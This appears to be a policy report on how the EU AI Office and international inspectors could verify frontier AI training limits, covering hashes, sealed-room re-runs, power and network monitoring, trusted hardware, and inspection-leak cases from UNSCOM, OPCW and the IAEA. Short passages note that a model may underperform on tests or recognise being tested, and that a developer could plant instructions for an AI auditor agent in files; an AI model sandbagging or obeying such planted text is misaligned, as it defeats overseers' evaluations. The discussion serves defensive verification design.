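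Cornelißen reports that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by 10 September and was testing both. Two American developers have let a foreign public body test some of their strongest models, which makes it harder for any government to argue that such access is unthinkable.

Developers have mostly cooperated. The Commission reports that most of the relevant companies have signed its voluntary Code of Practice, which explains how to meet the Act's duties. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, complaining of legal uncertainty. No developer seems to have publicly refused a request on trade secret grounds since August. Lawyers still dispute whether the Act covers these incidents at all, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

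The US government criticised the draft Code in 2025 but does not appear to have objected publicly to the access powers specifically. American complaints tend to be about cost. Nagrath (2026), in *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation*, argues that the Act falls disproportionately on American firms and could weaken them against China. Washington may be waiting to object until the AI Office first demands an American company's weights, which would test its attitude much better than a questionnaire.

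The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment to the Act in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems, as the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains. Cornelißen gives the new dates as 2027 and 2028. The powers over general-purpose models still began on 2 August 2026, as planned.

The same amendment also gave the Commission power to inspect AI systems inside very large online platforms and systems that a company builds on its own model. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) reported that a draft regulation of 12 October would again let only outside advisers see the unredacted file. The Commission planned to adopt the regulation by the end of the year.

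### Where the powers run out

The Act applies to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based (see the text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The EU's leverage therefore depends on developers wanting European customers. D could withdraw its model from the EU and keep its next one out. Chinese companies that left the New York Stock Exchange escaped American audit inspectors in the same way.

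Models that a developer keeps for its own use are the most serious gap. The Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. OpenAI reported that a model for internal use only had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face break-in. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that such models may still fall under the Act, while *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) presents the question as open. An international AI agreement would have to settle it, because otherwise a state could hide a forbidden training run by not selling the model. The agreement's duties should apply to the chips and the training run, regardless of who uses the resulting model.

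The Office also depends heavily on what developers choose to tell it. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, three campaign groups asked the EU to build its own capacity to verify developers' claims, including those about computing power, because the strictest duties depend on self-declaration. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’*, adds that developers still partly decide for themselves what counts as safe and when they have tested enough, so access alone would not be enough to determine whether a model complies. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the leading laboratories, which would help with both problems but expose far more secrets to officials.

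Developers outside the EU also have reason to doubt that the Commission is neutral. It investigates, accuses and fines developers, subject to review by the EU's own courts, and it is also responsible for helping European AI companies grow. At the AI Board's meeting on 18 November, it briefed member states on scaling up European AI products. The open letter lists benefits to European companies among its reasons for full enforcement. None of this shows that the Commission would pass an American developer's secrets to a European one, which Article 339 forbids. But State A would have good grounds to refuse inspectors whose employer also promoted D's competitors.

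The arrangement is also one-sided, since American companies must open their models to European evaluators but American officials have no right in return to examine a French developer's weights. The EU can insist on this because it controls entry to a large market, but rival AI powers would have to offer each other equal access, as the six countries with centrifuge halls did.

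## Ways to check a model without copying it

D's best counter-offer to the European Commission was to let experts use the model at D's own site while the weights stayed on its servers. Rival powers would want more protection, because D would worry about what information a foreign inspector could take from the terminal, and the inspector would worry that D had substituted a different model. Researchers have designed checks for that degree of distrust. Most of them put D's secrets into a computer that cannot communicate freely and outputs little more than a yes or no.

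Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the inspectors' job into four claims:

- D did the work it declared.
- The declared work obeys the rules.
- D ran no other large jobs on its declared chips.
- D has no large stock of undeclared chips.

A cheater has to get past only one of these checks, so the arrangement is about as strong as the weakest check. The dispute in the example case is about other large jobs run on declared chips.

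Inspectors can test all four claims without a copy of the model. Several methods use a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file. Any change to the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody can rebuild the file from its hash. Other methods use trusted hardware, chips built to run a computation privately and produce a signed record of what they ran.

| Inspectors' question | Least information that answers it | How to get it | State of the method in December 2026 |
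|---|---|---|---|
| How many chips are at the site? | A count, and serial numbers for a sample | Visits and cameras | Usable now |
| Did they run one large job? | Chips and times for each job, and which jobs continued earlier ones | Job logs, checked against power and network records | Logs usable now; power readings weak on their own |
| Is a declared run what D says it is? | Yes or no for each sampled piece | Hashes recorded during the run, then re-running random pieces in a sealed room | Early pilots |
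| Which data did D use? | Yes or no for each rule about data | A program that searches the data in the sealed room | Mostly research |
| How does the model behave? | Test scores, or pass or fail | Tests in the sealed room or on trusted hardware | Small pilots |

In the example case, the inspectors need only the first two answers, plus some way to test whether D's records are true.

### Counting chips

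Inspectors can count chips with almost no technology. The host state declares how many chips each site holds and lists their serial numbers. Inspectors walk through the site, check a random sample of chips against the list, and leave cameras that would record anyone removing a rack. Scher and Thiergart (2024) judged in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that such inspections could begin immediately. The inspections reveal the developer's computing capacity, which its chip supplier already knows.

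Chips could also report their own location. A server sends the chip a message, the chip signs its reply with a secret key, and the server times the exchange. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres, and servers in other places narrow the area. But a state that extracted the key could send the replies from anywhere, and MIRI warns that current chips are not designed to stop a well-resourced attacker from extracting it.

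The chip count puts an upper bound on how much computation a site can do. At full speed, D's 100,000 chips could perform 2.5 × 10^26 operations in 29 days, two and a half times the limit. A site whose yearly maximum is far below the limit needs little further checking, unless it could work together with other sites.

### Power and network records

Every operation uses energy, so inspectors could meter a developer's power to estimate how much it computed, but the developer could mislead them. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, tested the method against an operator who tries to do this. On an NVIDIA A100 chip, the energy for one operation varied about 25-fold, from 0.8 to 19.5 trillionths of a joule, mostly depending on how precisely the chip stored its numbers. A developer could therefore do the declared work with low-energy operations, let the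 inspectors assume that it used high-energy ones, and use the difference for a hidden job.

The study expressed hidden work as a share of the computation the chip could do at top speed. In the worst case, a power reading could not rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times that amount. The share can exceed one because hidden work may use a faster number format than the declared work. If both use the same format, the worst case is 0.66. These are upper limits that may be impossible to reach with a real schedule, but the study constructed a schedule that hides at least 0.41.

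At D's site, hidden work running at 41% of top speed would reach about 10^26 operations in 29 days, enough for a whole run at the limit. A power meter alone therefore cannot rule out a secret run at D. If the inspectors can also re-run the declared work and measure the resources it really uses, the hidden share falls to as little as 5.9%. At that share, a secret run at the limit would take 196 days. D's chips are a newer type, so these figures are only a guide.

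Other tests are still limited to a single chip. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) used recordings of the current drawn by one NVIDIA H200, with stretches of training hidden inside work declared as serving customers.

A very good sensor could leak secrets. Kimpson and colleagues point to experiments in which observers worked out a model's architecture from a chip's magnetic field or its memory traffic. D could fairly ask for a meter that records only the average for each minute, which would still give the total energy.

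Unlike power readings, network limits can prevent some cheating. Chips that train one model together must constantly exchange results, while chips that run a model for customers send out only text. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a site into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and a very slow one to the outside. Inspectors would need access to the cables but not the code.

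To train a model with a trillion weights, each group might have to send about a terabyte per update. That takes 2.2 hours over a one-gigabit connection, so 10,000 updates would take two and a half years. Newer training methods make the limit less effective because groups can work alone for longer and exchange far less data. The limit would also slow D's legitimate training, so it suits sites that D says only serve customers.

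### Hashes recorded in advance

Inspectors need records that D cannot secretly change after an accusation. Hashes make that possible if D starts recording them before any dispute:

1. While a job runs, D computes a hash of its code, its data and each saved version of the model.
2. D sends the hashes to the inspectorate at once and keeps the files.
3. Later, the inspectors pick a hash, and D has to produce the file that matches it.

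A matching file proves that D had the file when it sent the hash and has not changed it since. If D deletes the file, it cannot answer the challenge. The inspectors learn when D saved something, but nothing about its contents. Someone could work out a short entry by hashing every likely job name and looking for a match, unless D adds random characters to the entry before hashing it.

Hashes could also settle the dispute over whether D split one large run into twenty small jobs. If the agreement requires D to hash the model at the start and end of each job, a job that continues an earlier one will start with the hash on which the earlier one ended. The inspectors can follow the chain of matching hashes and add up the operations without opening a file. D could break the chain by changing a single weight between jobs, but the next job would then start from a model with no recorded origin. The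 agreement should therefore require every job to start either from a recorded version or from random numbers chosen by an agreed procedure.

D might still send false hashes, or none for a secret job. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device that hashes everything passing through the cables between a data centre and the outside world, without either country having to trust a chip that the other made. A glass splitter with no electronics copies the light in the fibre that carries the hashes out, so D can check that the device sends only hashes. The device also rewrites the timing and spare fields of network messages, where either side could hide information.

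Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. They designed it for traffic with customers, not for the much heavier traffic between chips during training. The device would make it hard for D to send out a secret model unnoticed, but it would not stop D from training one or using it inside the building. Guards would still have to stop people from carrying drives out.

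### Re-running random pieces in a sealed room

To find out whether the hashed records are true, inspectors can repeat some of the work and compare results. *If you can't trust then verify* describes a version in which the weights never leave D's site:

1. The inspectors choose a record at random.
2. D copies the files needed to repeat that piece of work into a room at its own site, whose only connections to the outside are fibres that both sides can watch.
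3. The inspectors' computer checks the files against the hashes, repeats the calculation and compares the result with the recorded one.
4. The computer sends out a signed message stating whether the result matched and whether the work was allowed.
5. D reads the message before it leaves.

After each check, both sides would have to erase the computer's memory. Under this arrangement, the inspectors' machine processes D's weights without the inspectors ever handling them.

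If inspectors run a thousand checks, and each releases a 256-bit hash and a yes or no, the total is 257,000 bits, or about 32 kilobytes. A model with a trillion weights takes up a terabyte when each weight is stored at 8 bits, a common way to shrink a finished model. That is about 31 million times as much, so nobody could smuggle out the model this way.

Thirty-two kilobytes could still hold about 5,000 words, enough to describe a new architecture, if a machine were rigged to send text instead of hashes. D should therefore compute each hash itself and block any it receives that doesn't match. That leaves a thousand yes-or-no answers, which could hold about twenty words.

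The number of checks depends on how much cheating the inspectors want to rule out. If a share p of the records is false and the inspectors check k of them at random, then:

chance of finding at least one false record = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If 1% of the records are false, 300 checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one false record. Cankaya and colleagues give another example, in which 0.1% are false and 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of finding one. These chances don't depend on the size of the site.

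Inspectors should sample random moments of chip time rather than random records. If a developer hides its whole run in one false record out of 10,000, a random sample of 300 records has only a 3% chance of including it. When inspectors sample chip time, a job that uses many chips for a month is much more likely to come up than a small one. A 29-day run on all of a site's chips takes up 8% of the site's yearly chip time, so 37 random checks would have a 95% chance of hitting it.

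The time and storage needed depend on how often D saves the model. If each check repeats one minute of the whole site's training, a room with 1,000 similar chips needs about 100 minutes per check, or 62 hours for all 37. At $2 per chip per hour, that costs about $123,000. D would have to save the model every minute, which adds up to about 42,000 terabytes over 29 days. Saving once an hour would cut the storage to about 700 terabytes, but the same room would then need 154 days for the 37 checks. Checking customer service takes much less computing, because each check can repeat a single answer.

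### How a cheat could pass the re-run

D could invent a training record that gives the right result when someone reruns part of it. Baker and colleagues describe several ways to do this: joining pieces of different runs, ordering the data to steer the model towards a chosen result, or submitting "training" code that simply copies finished weights out of the data. Random starting weights and a random data order defeat many of these tricks. Inspectors can also test whether the model remembers the data it supposedly saw last, since models tend to remember recent data. Researchers have run only limited experiments on these defences.

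Under an agreement that limits operations, padding is harder to catch. D claims that a permitted job used more computation than it did, and uses the spare chips for a secret job. For example, it could submit code full of calculations that it never ran. Baker and colleagues suggest having a compiler and an AI model look for useless steps, but they consider this one of the harder problems.

Honest records can also fail a check. The same calculation can give slightly different numbers on different chips, so *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) uses hashes to check that nobody changed the files and accepts small differences in the recomputed results. Even with this allowance, if one honest record in a thousand failed, 300 checks would produce at least one false alarm 26% of the time. A working draft by Cankaya, *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, warns that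 an agreement would collapse if inspectors treated every fault as cheating. If they excused every mismatch as a fault, though, cheating would go unpunished. The draft calls for agreed steps that each reveal a little more information until both sides know the cause. Repeating the check on a third party's computer in the same room would be a sensible first step.

Engineers have begun to build these systems. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* reports that the firm is building a pilot re-running system with network taps on one rack of H200 chips. Lucid Computing has equipped racks of H100s for a government-funded team to attack, and that team publishes its results, including failures. Both companies want this market to grow, so their optimism is expected. But according to Amodo, leading figures from all the major developers asked the US government to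 support such tools on 28 July 2026, which suggests that companies with many secrets don't see verification itself as a threat.

### Testing data and behaviour in the same room

If an agreement bans certain training data, such as biological sequences that could help someone make a weapon, a program in the sealed room can search D's hashed dataset and report only whether it found any. D keeps its sources and cleaning rules secret. However, D could evade the search by encoding the sequences as ordinary-looking text. To catch this, Baker and colleagues suggest comparing the statistics of the data with those of normal text and asking D to show where random samples came from.

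To test a model's behaviour, the developer loads the weights onto a computer, the inspectors load their questions, and the computer returns scores. The inspectors never see the weights, and the developer cannot train the model on the questions because it never sees them. A hash of the weights shows that the tested model is the one the developer declared. Inspectors can also check that the developer sells the same model, for example by using the tested weights to reproduce a few answers that customers received.

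A fixed list of questions may miss an ability that a curious expert would find by asking follow-up questions. Human testers could ask them, but they would remember what they saw. Baker and colleagues suggest using AI agents as auditors, since inspectors can erase an agent's memory afterwards. In 2025 they were unsure when agents would be reliable enough, and agents have since become much better at software work. But both sides would have to trust the agent, and the developer would have a strong incentive to hide instructions to the agent in the files it reads.

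The tests are also imperfect. A model may perform worse than it can, either because D trained it to or because it recognises a test. MIRI notes that AI abilities are still growing faster than evaluators can measure them. A sealed room can protect D's secrets and ensure that the scores are reported truthfully, but it cannot make the tests better at measuring what a model can do.

### A computer centre both sides trust

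The inspectors might not trust a room on State A's territory, where State A controls the building and the power supply. Both sides could instead build a computer centre elsewhere, perhaps in a neutral country. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report from Oxford, combines such a centre with simple monitoring devices in each country's data centres. The devices record what the chips did, and the shared centre checks the records privately.

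Baker and colleagues describe how two rivals could share control of a computer. The inspecting side supplies the chips and guards them, so it can trust the results. The inspected side guards the outer room, supervises the operators, searches people as they leave and limits what data the cables carry. It may also line the room with metal to block radio signals.

One shared centre could serve many countries and reuse the same carefully checked machines. But D would have to send its weights and code away from its own site, which it wants to avoid, and trust foreign guards with them. Scher and Thiergart call a computing facility that all parties trust "a tall order". For checks on its weights, D would accept a room at its own site more readily. The shared centre suits less valuable material, such as job records.

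Harack and colleagues concluded in July 2025 that states could not yet verify rules on data-centre computing, but could do so after five years of serious effort. They deliberately made pessimistic assumptions, such as that developers will be able to spread a large run over many small sites with little loss. Scher and Thiergart were somewhat more hopeful about the near term, because inspectors' physical access to the machines can often replace technology that isn't ready.

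### Trusted hardware

Inspectors could test a model on trusted hardware, a secure chip, instead of in a sealed room. The developer encrypts the model's weights and the inspectors encrypt their test questions. Each side releases its key only after the chip proves that it is running a program both have read and approved. The chip then runs the test, signs the result and keeps everything else hidden.

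Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the nonprofit OpenMined used H100 chips to test a model without exposing its weights or the test questions, though only on small systems that no customer used. Cloud companies sell similar protection, and *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) concludes that running language models with such protection is becoming practical.

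Checking training this way is further off. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still rates the technology as needing research before anyone could use it for governance. It also repeats an older finding that the chips' private mode did not work for jobs spread over many chips, although NVIDIA had suggested its next generation would support such jobs.

More fundamentally, D owns the chips, and State A can send engineers to open them. Attackers with physical access have broken trusted hardware before. A state may also distrust the manufacturer. China, for example, would have little reason to accept the signature of a chip designed by an American company. Weaknesses in a chip's circuits usually cannot be repaired after it is made, and Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion.

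Trusted hardware is therefore most useful as an extra barrier inside the sealed room, where inspectors also control access to it. It would protect D if someone took a drive out of the room.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets one person convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose Anna wants to convince Ben, who is colour-blind, that two otherwise identical balls have different colours. Ben shows her the balls, puts them behind his back, swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again, and Anna tells him whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, she would be guessing, and she would get 20 right in a row only about once in a million tries. After enough correct answers Ben is convinced, but he still doesn't know which ball is which colour.

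Computers can also prove the result of a calculation without revealing its inputs. D could send a hash of its job log and then prove that the entries behind the hash add up to less than 10^26 operations, without showing any of them. That would remove even D's reasonable objection to revealing its pattern of stops and restarts. The US publication Lawfare has proposed privacy-preserving computation of this general kind for an agreement between the United States and China, so that each could check the other's compliance while seeing only the result.

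A sum over a log is a small calculation, and cryptocurrencies already use comparable proofs. But the proof shows only that the total matches the log, so a false log would pass too. To prove that a training run happened as declared, D would need a proof covering every operation in the run, and producing that proof takes far more computing than the run itself. If it took a thousand times as much, D's whole site would need 79 years to prove one 29-day run.

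The proofs also have to establish what inspectors need to know. Kimpson and colleagues cite work showing that an operator can easily pass some proofs about running a model by using a "hollow" one. Cankaya's draft treats zero-knowledge proofs as "plan B", to replace the sealed room if they mature. That order seems right, because waiting for a perfect method would mean having no inspections in the meantime.

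### Asking people

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle check all four claims on its own. Three are technical: security features in the chips, network taps, and sensors such as power meters combined with re-running computations. The others are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. A large training run needs many people, any of whom may disclose what they know.

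Interviews are the quickest of these checks to set up and need no new hardware. Inspectors could ask D's engineers a short, agreed list of questions, such as whether they worked on a training run longer than three weeks, with a lawyer present to stop questions about methods. A government would find it hard to make hundreds of people tell the same lie, and OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, while Google listed 1,254 to Gemini.

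A state could give a secret project to a few trusted people, and AI agents now do much of the work that once needed a large team. Staff also fear their own governments more than they trust a foreign inspector. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by scientific advisers, therefore lists protection for whistleblowers alongside software and hardware methods. An angry employee could easily make a false accusation in an interview, so inspectors should use interviews mainly to decide which records to check.

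### How much assurance an audit can give

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sorts audits of AI companies into four levels by how much the auditor has to take on trust. Its dates for the two highest levels were based on the assumption that large investments would begin soon.

| Level | What auditors see | Could they detect a secret training run? | Rough cost | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
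|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The model from outside, with filters on or off, and the company's statements | No | $300,000–600,000 | Already possible |
| 2 | Parts of the model's workings, samples of logs, records of chip use | No | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3 | All models, training data and detailed chip accounts, over several years | Most large ones | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
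| 4 | The same, with tamper-evident records and surprise inspections | Even fairly small ones | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

State A's inspectors can answer their question only with an audit at one of the top two levels. They want to report almost exactly what Brundage and colleagues give as a sample finding for Level 3: "compute accounting confirms no undisclosed runs exceeding the agreed threshold." Brundage and colleagues think Level 4 may be necessary to verify cooperation between the United States and China, because a Level 3 auditor still assumes that nobody has tampered with the monitoring equipment.

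These levels describe audits of a company's whole approach to safety, and such audits would expose far more of D's secrets than checking a limit on operations requires. Inspectors who only need to check chip use could seek Level 3 certainty about that without examining D's training data or internal messages. Cost should not be an obstacle, since several million dollars a year is very little beside the $3 billion that D's chips cost.

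The dates now look optimistic. With the re-running systems still on single racks in 2026, a tested system for 100,000 chips by late 2027 would need very fast progress. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 24 November 2026) is more cautious. It divides the methods into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based ones, notes that their maturity varies, and calls for more research and testing with governments and industry before anyone settles on practical arrangements. Chinese and Western researchers wrote the paper together, which is encouraging because a device that only one side helped to design would have little chance of acceptance.

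### Where the methods run out

The technical checks at D's site cover only chips that the inspectors know about. State A could run a forbidden job on 8,000 chips in an unmarked building and reach the limit in a year, while D passed every check. Cankaya and colleagues' device does not cover undeclared computers. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) examined ten ways to detect secret training or secret data centres, some of which need little or no access to the suspected country, and described how each might be evaded.

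Tracking chips is probably the best defence, because few companies can make them. Inspectors could check random samples of chips from the time they leave the factory until they are scrapped. Chips sold before an agreement are harder to trace, and they will matter for several years. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues also depends on tracking chips, which is one reason it would bring even small clusters into monitored facilities.

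A hash can't show that a record was true when it was made. Re-running a job exposes a false description of it, but D might not record the job at all. Suppose D reports that 30,000 of its chips stood idle for repairs when they were training a model. Inspectors would have no job to re-run, but they could check the power meter, even though it is a weak measure of operations. A busy H100 can draw about 700 watts and an idle one perhaps 100, so the chips would draw 18 megawatts more than if they were idle, about an eighth of the site's usual load. Inspectors could also visit the 30,000 chips without warning.

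In the example case, the agreement did not require D to record hashes, so the inspectors cannot use them for the suspected month. D may still have files to re-run, but it has had time to alter them. The inspectors would have to rely on records held by outside companies. Future agreements should require hashes from the day a site switches on its chips, because nothing done later can replace them.

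D may also hold data that it cannot put in any room, such as hospital records or questions from an army. A rival might learn something even from a yes or no answer about a secret military project. An agreement could let D set aside some chips that inspectors never examine, as long as they can confirm the number and check that no fast cable connects those chips to the rest. At 40% of top speed, 5,000 such chips would need 19 months to reach 10^26 operations. A larger reserve would take less time, and D could combine it with secret chips elsewhere, so the parties should negotiate its size from the start.

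## What happens when inspectors leak or spy

Even with sealed rooms and hashes, inspectors have to count D's chips, read its logs and interview its engineers. D may fear the inspectors more than the inspection itself. One of them could work for a foreign intelligence service or later join a rival, and a hacker could steal whatever they bring back to headquarters.

### Listening equipment in Iraq

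The clearest case of a government using inspections to spy comes from Iraq. In 1991 the UN Security Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to rid Iraq of chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. Iraqi security units kept hiding material from its inspectors. In 1996 UNSCOM's chairman, Rolf Ekeus, let inspectors carry commercial radio scanners into Iraq to record the units' coded messages, which analysts in Britain, Israel and the United States deciphered. In 1998 the United States took over the operation and installed automatic equipment that relayed the messages to its National Security Agency.

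American officials confirmed this in January 1999, in a Washington Post article that Klevnas reproduced in *Simple summary of UNSCOM and spying?* They said they had given UNSCOM's leaders everything relevant to its work and kept the rest, including material that might help to destabilise Saddam Hussein's government. They argued in their defence that the units hiding the weapons also guarded the president and used the same radio frequencies for both, so nobody could listen to one activity without hearing the other. Ekeus had warned Security Council members of this in 1997. But UNSCOM could not check what Washington was keeping back, and some of its officials suspected that this included relevant material.

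In a more serious charge that remains unproven, the Post reported in March 1999 that American technicians had hidden antennas in the equipment that sent UNSCOM's camera images to Baghdad and used them to intercept military communications unrelated to banned weapons. According to Springer, in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, the White House and the State Department would not comment directly, while Ekeus, his successor Richard Butler and UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan all denied knowing of such an operation.

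Iraq had already banned the inspections on 5 August 1998, five months before the spying reports appeared, as Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* notes. But the reports made it much harder to send UNSCOM back. Russia called for its abolition, and Butler, already facing criticism, announced that he would not seek another term. Inspectors did not return until November 2002, under a new body called UNMOVIC. Iraq had obstructed UNSCOM for years, but its complaint about spying was partly true.

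A UN panel advised using UN employees as inspectors wherever possible, because governments had lent UNSCOM much of its staff and paid their salaries. According to the Acronym Institute, the panel also wanted intelligence sharing to be "one-way only", so that governments could give tips to inspectors but get nothing back. UNMOVIC's 270 staff came from 44 countries, with 10% from the United States, according to The Irish Times' *Blix offers assurances on 'spies'*.

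D's logs raise the same problem as the Iraqi radio traffic, because the file that would reveal a forbidden run also shows roughly when D's next model is due. An AI inspectorate should therefore analyse the logs itself. If it sent them to a member government with better analysts, that government would learn roughly when the model is due as well as whether D had carried out a forbidden run.

### The hacking attempt in The Hague

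In April 2018 Dutch officials expelled four Russians whom they identified as military intelligence officers. The men had parked a hired car beside the headquarters of the OPCW, the chemical weapons inspectorate, with equipment in the boot for breaking into Wi-Fi networks. At the time the OPCW was examining the nerve agent attack on Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in Salisbury, England, and an alleged chemical attack in Douma, Syria.

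The Dutch defence ministry published the men's passports and photographs of their equipment in October 2018, and American prosecutors charged them the same day. The Dutch said they had stopped the operation before it succeeded. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, called the men's trip routine. The Dutch evidence is strong, but no court has tried the men, and nobody has shown which files they wanted.

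The attempt does not seem to have reduced cooperation with the OPCW. Russia remained a member, and no government is known to have refused chemical inspectors because of it. But OPCW (2023) reported continuing cyberattacks, some of them extremely advanced and specifically targeted. The OPCW keeps its more sensitive information on a network with no internet connection, and an AI inspectorate should do the same from its first day.

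### Iran's accusations against the IAEA

In June 2025 Iranian media reported that documents obtained from Israel showed the IAEA had given Israel the names of nuclear scientists whom Israel later killed. The next month a senior member of parliament said officials had found suspicious chips in inspectors' shoes. In 2026 Iranian officials were still accusing the agency of passing on secrets.

Nobody outside Iran appears to have confirmed these claims, and Israel had other ways to learn the names. Its agents had stolen Iran's nuclear archive in 2018, and the Security Council had published some scientists' names when it imposed sanctions. Some confidential information does leak, though, and journalists usually obtain the IAEA's regular reports on Iran within hours of member governments receiving them.

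Iran's foreign minister also blamed the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, for a report that led the agency's board to declare Iran in breach of its obligations on 12 June 2025, the day before Israel attacked. The report should not count as a leak, because publishing conclusions is an inspectorate's job.

On 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation, and inspectors left within days. Some returned in August, but by November they had not visited the bombed enrichment plants. The leak claims helped to justify the law, though the bombing and the board's vote probably mattered more. An inspectorate that cannot show who has read its files will struggle to refute even a false accusation of leaking.

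None of these three cases involves a company's trade secret, which is consistent with Mahley's testimony that the United States had lost no commercial secrets to chemical inspections. This is only modest reassurance for D, because few chemical plants hold anything as valuable or as easy to carry away as an unpublished training method.

### What the OPCW collects and where it keeps it

The Chemical Weapons Convention has the most detailed rules for protecting secrets during inspections. OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* sets out the duties, and a longer policy, last revised in OPCW (2017), explains how to carry them out. A drafter of AI inspection rules could borrow these in roughly the order they protect a secret, starting with limits on what inspectors collect.

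Inspectors may request only the information they need for their task, and may not record anything unrelated that they happen to see. Their report may contain only facts relevant to compliance. At D's site, the report could state how many operations the largest chain of jobs used and whether the total passed 10^26, without saying what the jobs were for.

The state that supplies confidential information to the OPCW then grades it as Restricted, Protected or Highly Protected, according to the damage a leak would do and the advantage it would give someone else. The state may not use the grade to hide a violation. The top grade can cover diagrams of a production process, its technical settings and detailed customer lists. D's job times would probably be Protected, and any code or settings Highly Protected.

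Photographs, plans and similar documents that inspectors need only for one facility may stay locked up there. This is the most valuable rule for AI, because someone who hacks the inspectorate's headquarters cannot steal logs kept in D's building. But D then controls the evidence, so the inspectorate should hold hashes of the logs.

The OPCW must also send its members the data they need to be sure that others are complying, so one careless government can expose a secret. Members must explain on request how they protect this information, but only 123 of 193 had done so by mid-2022. The OPCW recorded 40 confidentiality incidents between its 2018 review and its next one. Seventeen of them occurred in 2020, almost all because governments had sent confidential material in ways that broke the rules. An AI inspectorate could avoid much of this risk by sending governments only its findings, not the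 underlying data.

### Objecting to an inspector

Under the convention's inspection rules, the OPCW tells each state which inspectors it proposes to use, and the state has 30 days to reject any of them. Once notified of an inspection, the state can no longer remove anyone from the team.

A state can abuse its right to reject inspectors. In September 2023 Iran barred about a third of the IAEA's most experienced inspectors assigned there, including experts on enrichment. The IAEA protested, but its agreement with Iran allowed this. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, if rejections leave too few inspectors, the Director-General can take the problem to the Executive Council. An AI agreement could go further by letting a state reject up to, say, a fifth of the listed inspectors without explanation and requiring a reason for any rejection beyond that.

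### An investigation of two inspectors

OPCW staff sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave, and the annex forbids them to disclose confidential information even after that. The Director-General must investigate if there is sufficient indication of a breach or if a member state alleges one.

The OPCW has used this procedure in a dispute among its staff. In May 2019 a group critical of the OPCW posted on its website an engineering assessment of the gas cylinders found at Douma. The assessment, written by an inspector who had played a minor part in the OPCW's investigation, cast doubt on the official findings.

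Outside investigators interviewed 29 people over the following months. According to the OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020), the author had given university professors a USB drive containing Highly Protected material and had shown the assessment to at least seven colleagues who had no need to see it. A second inspector had left the organisation but kept discussing confidential information with its staff. Both refused to cooperate, and the investigators never established who had given the assessment to the website.

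The investigators knew who had written the document and could examine email records, but they still could not trace the leak. An inspector who described D's training method to a friend would leave far less evidence. The two inspectors seem to have acted because they thought the OPCW had reached the wrong conclusion, and their supporters regard them as whistleblowers. An AI inspectorate should let staff record dissent that member governments can read in confidence, so that staff don't have to leak it to be heard.

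### A commission without a case

If a state and the OPCW cannot settle a dispute over a breach, the dispute can go to the Confidentiality Commission. The commission has 20 members, four from each of five regions. It tries mediation first and then issues a non-binding report. It can make a binding decision only when two states agree to that in advance.

The OPCW's Confidentiality Commission does not appear to have decided any cases. OPCW (2016) said that nobody had called on it since its creation in 1997. In May 2024, the OPCW's deputy head, Odette Melono, was still describing practice on invented cases and readiness to act "if called upon" in *Opening Statement to the Twenty-Sixth Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission*. The lack of cases may mean that inspectors have kept companies' secrets, or that the commission is not worth using, since a company cannot bring a case itself and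 a state that brought one would get only a recommendation.

Under the annex, the organisation "shall not be held liable" for breaches by its staff, and the policy leaves compensation to member states. Staff are immune from prosecution and lawsuits, and the Director-General may waive that immunity only after a serious breach that has caused damage and that investigators have traced to a particular person. American law lets a company claim compensation from its own government, but a company in a country without such a law could lose a secret and receive nothing.

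### Inspectors whom developers want to hire

A developer's most valuable secrets may be ideas that an inspector can remember, so locked cabinets and offline networks protect them only partly. The gap in pay between inspectors and AI engineers adds to the risk. In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026) put the pay of IAEA and OPCW inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior machine-learning engineers working on the most advanced models may earn $500,000 to $3 million. They also note that the OPCW already loses expertise because it limits employment to seven years. An AI inspectorate with the same limit would push out its most experienced people after they had seen inside every major developer.

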